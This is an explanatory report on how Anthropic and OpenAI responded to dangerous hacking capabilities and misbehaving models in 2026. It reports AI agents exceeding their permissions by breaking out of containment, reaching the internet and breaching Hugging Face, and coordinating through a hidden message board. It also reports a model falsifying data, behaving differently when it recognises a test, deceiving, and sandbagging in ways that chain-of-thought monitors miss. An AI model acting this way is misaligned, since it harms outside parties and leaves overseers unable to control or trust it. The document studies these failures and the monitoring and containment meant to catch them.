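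Organizations that searched their own code seem to have done better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's count of 629 leaves out repairs that partners made to their own software, so the programme's total must be higher. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed.

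The head start was therefore short for the amount of repair work. By the May count, maintainers had fixed about one in sixteen of the reported open-source flaws, and Fable 5 came out less than three weeks later. From then on, the unrepaired software depended largely on Fable 5's safeguards for protection. VulnCheck points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws, and suggests that the danger was overstated. But attacks would also have been rare if restricted access had worked, so that figure can't establish whether the danger was overstated.

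### Was the restraint good for business?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how capable it is. Hardly anyone could check Anthropic's claims, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at launch and the company was keeping them secret.

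Anthropic answered that publishing the details would help attackers. It admitted that withholding them made its claims hard to verify, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the secret reports. When it later releases a report, anyone can check the text against its fingerprint. A match would prove that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw was serious. The outside tests are better evidence, and they support the company's claims about exploits. Schneier's doubts are more reasonable for its claims about finding flaws, which Epoch AI was also unsure about.

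Glasswing also gave some of the world's richest technology companies access to the model. Once the free usage ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Stratechery argues that Anthropic's safety decisions regularly suit its business, but also that the company sincerely believes in them and that the cautious launch was justified. On this view, the commercial benefit is real but doesn't show that the stated reason was false.

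Other commentators suspected a shortage of computing power. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, more suitable chips were on the way, and competitors were slightly behind, so Anthropic could wait. A two-month delay fits that explanation. However, a shortage would more naturally lead to a high price or a waiting list than to a rule limiting partners to security work. It also doesn't explain why Fable 5 hands over security questions that customers would pay to have answered. Limited computing power may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait, but it probably wasn't the main reason. The company's own explanation in May was that its safeguards were too weak.

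### Instrumental and symbolic at once

Without the hacking results, Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos Preview as it had sold Opus 4.6 two months earlier. It had never before published a system card for a model it kept from general sale, and the later safeguards target the ability the tests revealed. The decision was therefore the clearest instrumental use of a dangerous-capability finding up to that point. The finding was also binding, since the company gave up general sales of its best model for two months. *Claude Mythos the System Card* compares the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, but describes the danger from Mythos Preview as far more concrete.

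The main weakness in this argument is that Anthropic had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company knows how long the model would have taken to reach customers without the finding. The finding may have cost the company less than two months of sales. Without it, though, it is harder to explain why the first users were organizations that maintain critical software.

Anthropic used the same finding symbolically on the same day, as a new argument for a position it already held. In its launch announcement, it called the model's abilities "another reason" for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. The test results also supported its reputation as the careful developer. Restricting the model made the warning more believable, because turning away customers suggested that the company meant it.

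Despite this, the decision was no less an instrumental use of the capability findings. Publicity would explain the decision instead only if Anthropic would have withheld a harmless model for the same attention, and there is no sign that it would have.

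## GPT-6 Astra: the first model OpenAI rated Critical

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview although its own policy would have allowed a release. Four months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

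### What Critical requires

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened (specially protected) target given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI reserves the Critical level for abilities that could create a new kind of severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

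The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, even if it never plans to sell the model, because someone could steal it or the model could attack the company's systems. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard when it published the framework in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

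### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and encrypted model weights. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability.

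OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. After other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and a good deal of work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wanted to run smaller-scale training and tests first and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

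OpenAI also began to monitor much more of its own research. Classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. From 7 August, this monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools, such as when it ran code.

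OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the share of OpenAI's total computing power must be smaller, because the estimate leaves out everything OpenAI doesn't monitor. It is still a large amount for a company that is usually short of computing power.

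On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. Four days later it formally rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

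### The evidence for the rating

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tried. In this benchmark, a model must turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, into a working exploit.

OpenAI did not fully trust this result, because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra exploited far more of them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

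Two further tests came closer to the definition of Critical. Experts at OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of a hardened operating system. They supervised for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, working with up to 64 subordinate agents, found previously unknown flaws in the browser and took control of the computer running it after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

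The security company Irregular and OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on larger sets of tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
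| Working out how a program functions without its source code, four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra was clearly a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results did not settle whether it was Critical. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published numerical cut-offs for its Critical biology tests but none for hacking. For example, the cut-off was 0.6 on a test of predicting how well altered viruses package their genetic material, and Astra scored 0.528.

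OpenAI could therefore have defended a High rating, but it chose the stricter Critical rating. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique of the system card, disputes several of OpenAI's other claims but mostly accepts this rating. Publicity is unlikely to explain the choice. A Critical rating does advertise how powerful a model is, but it also brought obligations that OpenAI could have avoided by rating the model High.

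### Did OpenAI halt development?

It did so only in part. Some training and testing of Astra met the new controls and continued through August, and the larger run restarted before the formal rating.

Whether this complied with the framework depends largely on the word "specified". OpenAI has to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it could do on paper in a day, long before building or testing them. In its August and September posts, OpenAI listed many new controls but did not say when it had settled on a Critical standard. Until 1 September it also had only a "cannot rule out" finding, but in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High based on the same kind of finding. If it had been equally cautious with Astra, it would have had to stop all further development on 7 August or show that the standard already existed.

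A complete stop would have prevented OpenAI from training Astra to behave better. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the more secure systems, and continuing under tight controls may well have been the safer choice. But the framework had a simple rule for the most dangerous models, and OpenAI replaced it with a judgement about each piece of work.

The finding still slowed OpenAI somewhat. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It had not announced a launch date before August, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. It could have been the full four weeks between the first warning and the launch only if OpenAI had been ready to release Astra on 7 August, and it probably wasn't. Outsiders also can't cleanly separate the finding's effects from those of the Hugging Face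 attack, which led to the two-week training pause and would have led to better security anyway. But OpenAI began monitoring all Astra's work with tools on the day of the Critical warning, and it explicitly linked the two.

### Which functions OpenAI withheld

General users got Astra without its strongest hacking functions. OpenAI offered these first to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people who defend computer systems. Defenders often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a test of more hazardous hacking tasks, even vetted users got full answers to only 3.5% of requests.

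However, the normal restrictions were not much tighter than before. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 5% of the same exploit requests without special access. The Critical finding mainly led OpenAI to delay the vetted programme, add stronger refusals and watch for harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI also set Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected these measures to block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems. False alarms could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

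### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI needed to show that criminals could not use Astra for severe attacks and that Astra would not carry out such attacks on its own initiative.

The evidence that the safeguards would stop criminals was fairly strong. Without the outer layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies tried to defeat the complete system, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, even though they could see which layer had blocked them and real attackers could not. OpenAI's own testers found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex even though testers had found six universal jailbreaks for it.

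Astra's own behaviour was harder to assess. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which models faced extremely difficult hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute got a more worrying result from a similar simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, for instance by inventing identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra did so in 2 of 500 attempts.

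The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated and might behave differently in a real one. The same caution applies to good results. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% and 51% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

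Astra was also harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra could do more without writing anything down and had more control over what it wrote. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra covertly did badly on a test on purpose, it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much better at catching obvious sabotage, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long, complex reasoning inside innocent text.

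OpenAI released Astra because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. Astra had evaded monitors mostly when told to, and in most tests it respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned a test.

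This argument relies on Astra's observed behavior as evidence that it is well aligned, but the monitoring results mean that such observation has become less reliable. Excluding the cases where Astra mentioned a test does not help if it can recognize one without writing that down. Under the framework, if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's public case holds up only if Astra has no inclination to use the ability, and Apollo considered the tests of that inclination weak.

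*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI was too confident about what Astra could not hide, and that some of its seemingly better behaviour might be a warning sign. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked, though nobody has shown that it was. Good behaviour in tests may be genuine, and the theory that a model is hiding something is hard to disprove with any test the model could recognize.

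OpenAI was less careful about this in its marketing, where it called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". This was a symbolic use of alignment results that one of OpenAI's own evaluators thought proved little. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

### Who decided, and what would have changed the decision

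OpenAI judged the safeguards itself. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company's leaders made the final decision. OpenAI published a summary that left out details that might help attackers. Outside testers examined parts of the system, but OpenAI did not report that any of them had endorsed the safeguards as a whole. The AI Security Institute made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall and noted that its time had been limited.

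The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the current version, promised stronger requirements for what those words meant in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, objected that the text specified no level of assurance for safeguards and so wasn't "much of a commitment". The objection mattered little while the models were limited. For Astra, OpenAI had to decide how sure it needed to be that the model would not help cause a catastrophe, and it never published an answer.

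OpenAI might have delayed the launch if an outside tester had found a universal jailbreak that preserved Astra's hacking skill, or if Astra had attacked the forbidden system as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over behavioural findings, which makes this more believable. But the worst result it did have for Astra, the loss of monitorability, did not delay the launch. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but did not say what the limit was.

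The short delay doesn't by itself show that OpenAI took the rating lightly. Much of the work on safeguards had begun with earlier models, and if good safeguards are ready in four weeks, there is no reason to wait longer. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI succeeded quickly or set a low standard.

### The rewritten framework that has not appeared

On 18 August, between the first warning and the formal rating, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and take better account of what future models could do and where they would operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite had already begun. OpenAI gave no completion date and published no draft.

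As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version still appears to be current. OpenAI's autumn proposals for safety documentation before advanced training runs may indicate the direction of the revision, but they do not replace the thresholds or the rule about halting development.

It is therefore uncertain whether the new text would have treated Astra differently. Given the revision's announced aims, OpenAI would probably have had to monitor all of Astra's tool use and secure its training before the first Critical warning instead of afterwards. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the release would have come later. The revision could even remove the requirement to halt work after a Critical finding. In August OpenAI let work continue if it met the new controls, and it could write that practice into the framework.

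OpenAI deserves credit for rating Astra under the existing Critical threshold and leaving the changes for later models. It could have rewritten the threshold while Astra was approaching it, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI still has not specified the level of assurance a Critical model needs for release. It could do so by stating, before it tests the next Critical model, how much outside testing the safeguards must withstand and how much loss of monitorability would stop a release.

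## OpenAI's paused training and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, while OpenAI was still developing Astra, a large group of its other AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out long series of actions with software tools. OpenAI had been testing how well these agents could exploit software flaws, and many of them looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to an OpenAI technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the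 agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and connected the two the next day.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and paused training again in September. Three days after it announced the second pause, news broke that it would not release its next major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model had behaved in tests.

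### Warnings before the attack

In the technical report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company described several earlier occasions on which it could have stepped in:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who dealt with an outage in July still did not know about the message board |
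| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board during a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After the outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted hacking evaluations on 7 July |
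| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff who investigated the June alert found that the agents were leaving each other messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network. They advised letting the run continue, perhaps because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert from one can look like a sign that the test is working. But eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and fixed the flaws they could see.

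A test score would have gone to the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI seems to have had no comparable process for reporting what agents did while working toward a score. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI also had monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, which it considered the riskiest uses, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because by then OpenAI had improved its monitors with this attack in mind. But the agents openly discussed attacking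 another company, which should not have been hard to detect.

The evaluation was riskier than ordinary use in other ways. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, as in its other capability tests, and did not watch the models' reasoning. In a later test, it found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. The models were also very persistent, and many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

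Some of the behaviour had started in training. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, asking for a missing file. When OpenAI looked back, it found that agents in one training run had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of the main findings of the investigation. OpenAI missed the warning because nobody was measuring the trend at the time, not because anyone saw it and ignored it.

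METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. OpenAI had stopped using one model internally after the model got around its restrictions, then restored access some weeks later. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July, a day before disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack.

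OpenAI therefore had general evidence that agents escape, and specific evidence that its own agents were doing so in May and June. It changed little in response until the agents had harmed another company.

### The first pause

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with the models derived from it, and it locked their weights away.

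Those measures dealt with the models and systems involved in the attack. The two-week pause went further because it covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. These models had not led the attack, so OpenAI was treating the attack as evidence about its training in general. The pause was a scaling decision, and an expensive one, because it delayed commercial models as well as research.

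OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 26 August, it wrote that it still wanted more evidence of good behaviour. The company had never quantified any of its conditions for restarting, so outsiders can't tell what it learned in those two days, or whether it just finished checks that were nearly complete.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a literature search for a standard for when a developer may resume after a pause found no numbers or solid framework. Policies mostly require the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, without defining "acceptable". The one exception found was a RAND scale for how well a company protects its models' weights. One academic proposal would set a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, but it doesn't define what counts as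 adequate for each capability.

A company can therefore follow its rules when it stops training and then be almost completely free to decide when to start again. Outsiders then have little to check, although a numerical standard written in advance could also have been wrong. Nobody had seen an attack like this before July, so OpenAI could hardly have known which measurements would show that its training was safe.

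### The second pause

On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. No one has reported any damage, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the internet access as limited and the cause as a configuration error.

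OpenAI's monitoring worked much better than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alert that exposed them. This time it raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. However, an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If this alert had top priority, staff were about two hours over the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set in August.

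OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the company's most capable models with tools, making it broader than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which people or models try to break the protections. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a replacement in a new run, with more attention to its behaviour. Abandoning a run is a stronger response than delaying one, because the company loses the computing power it has already used.

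The escape may not have been the only reason. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). For example, agents gathered public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. The Australian government had also recently revealed that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a health statistics website in June, and that the government learned of this only in September.

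OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. The other disclosures probably also played a part, given that a US Senate investigation was under way and lawmakers were calling for AI companies to slow down. No government body had ordered OpenAI to stop, so the pause was not imposed use. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

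### Why OpenAI resumed in October

On 23 October, four weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. It had tightened security and barred internet access during their training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangements. The company had built an offline environment with several layers of isolation, then used its strongest models and a large amount of computing power to attack it. The paper reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The agents had used the last two kinds of weakness in July, so OpenAI was testing its defences against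 the right threats.

In August, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were behaving well before it restarted its largest run. In October, it justified resuming mainly by arguing that the models could do little harm even if they misbehaved. This is probably the better argument for models still in training. OpenAI notes that such models may not have finished their safety training, so there is less reason to expect them to behave. Containment is also easier to check, because an attempt to escape either succeeds or fails, whereas a model may behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test.

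OpenAI can test its containment only with the models it already has. This is a weakness because the training is meant to produce a stronger model, which may find a route that the existing models missed. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, so it did not present the October fixes as permanent.

### Why OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

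*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its authority to finish a task. These faults are worse together because people can correct a model that reports overstepping its authority, but may not find out if it hides what it has done.

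News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had cancelled it, and *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also described a decision against release. The headline of *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) also indicated a cancellation, but the article's summary predicted delays. Jackson wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release but later called it a delay.

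Part of the confusion comes from how companies build these products. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but kept much of the work behind it. The company said it would keep the base model, the large general-purpose model that further training had turned into GPT-6.1 Astra, and use it for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. For customers, this would mean a longer wait for something better than GPT-6 Astra.

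OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model is clearly more honest about its actions and better at staying within its instructions, the finding affected more than the launch date. The most convincing evidence would be both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Without that comparison, people could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI fixed the faults or became more willing to accept them.

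### A behavioural finding that stopped a launch

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of the company stopping a release because of a behavioural finding. Its capability thresholds don't cover deception, but after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025, it had promised that behavioural problems could block a launch. The staff who objected to that update had only their impressions of it, whereas Jain had test results showing that Astra was worse than earlier models.

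Bad results on such tests are also more trustworthy than good ones, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which wouldn't explain a bad result. Tests can still exaggerate a fault, for instance if the scenario pushes a model towards deception, but OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with earlier models, which an unfair scenario should also have affected.

The finding counts as binding because acting on it hurt OpenAI. The company lost its planned October launch and had to deal with the news on the eve of DevDay, its annual event for software developers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI was only trying to make its technology seem powerful, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

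Two circumstances made the decision easier, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two other models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. It had also just paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, so it would have had trouble fixing GPT-6.1 Astra in time for October. Its realistic choice was between releasing the model with known faults and giving up the date.

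It is also unclear why OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra acceptable and its successor unacceptable. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, found this concerning because the model attacked even targets it had said were real. The different decisions may be justified if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, or if its faults appeared in ordinary work and not only in extreme scenarios. Outsiders cannot tell what standard OpenAI applied unless it publishes the results.

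Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one making it. A private company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and its competitors may not show the same restraint. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. Governments would then need early access to unfinished models and testers as skilled as the companies' own. In this case, OpenAI's own tests had caught the problem. His objection matters more for the next case, because OpenAI was free to ignore the result and outsiders might not have known.

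### How METR got into OpenAI

OpenAI had asked METR to look into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days, but invited the investigators back twice to answer their questions and give them more data. METR was unpaid, as usual, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. The investigators could read more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see.

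OpenAI limited METR's study to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR therefore had no mandate to examine why the warnings of May and June had not led anyone to stop the agents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions other than what the report noted. METR also said its investigators were aware while writing that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

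A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency for plane crashes has, with a law requiring it if necessary. The terms were restrictive compared with an official inquiry, but METR had no right to any access. OpenAI gave it more than it had first planned, including data that METR said it was missing.

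### Three dismissals

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation and had studied why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models easy to monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the structured arguments for safety that the company now wants before advanced training runs.

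OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, broken its policies and damaged trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press, it also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

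Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information for a news article about the methods behind Astra, and said the article had undermined their own work. Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's existing policies while the company was still inventing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. Wang said she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked IT to end her access when she no longer needed it, but IT had failed to do so. She said that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

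Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. His account conflicts with the impression OpenAI gave Fortune, though both could be accurate if the company objected to what he shared or how he shared it, and not to his talking to METR at all.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing confidential information or private details about the three. Employers are also entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the three answered several specific allegations, while OpenAI has made only general ones in public.

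Even if OpenAI was right about the misconduct, the dismissals may affect how staff share findings. Employees who don't know which conduct led to the dismissals may avoid outside contact that the company would permit. Korbak and colleagues said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would be sensible whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

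They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to limit its access. In September chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, and in November included it in a pilot of on-site assessments. How much the assessors learn will depend partly on whether OpenAI's staff feel free to talk to them.

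### Fears about unreleased models

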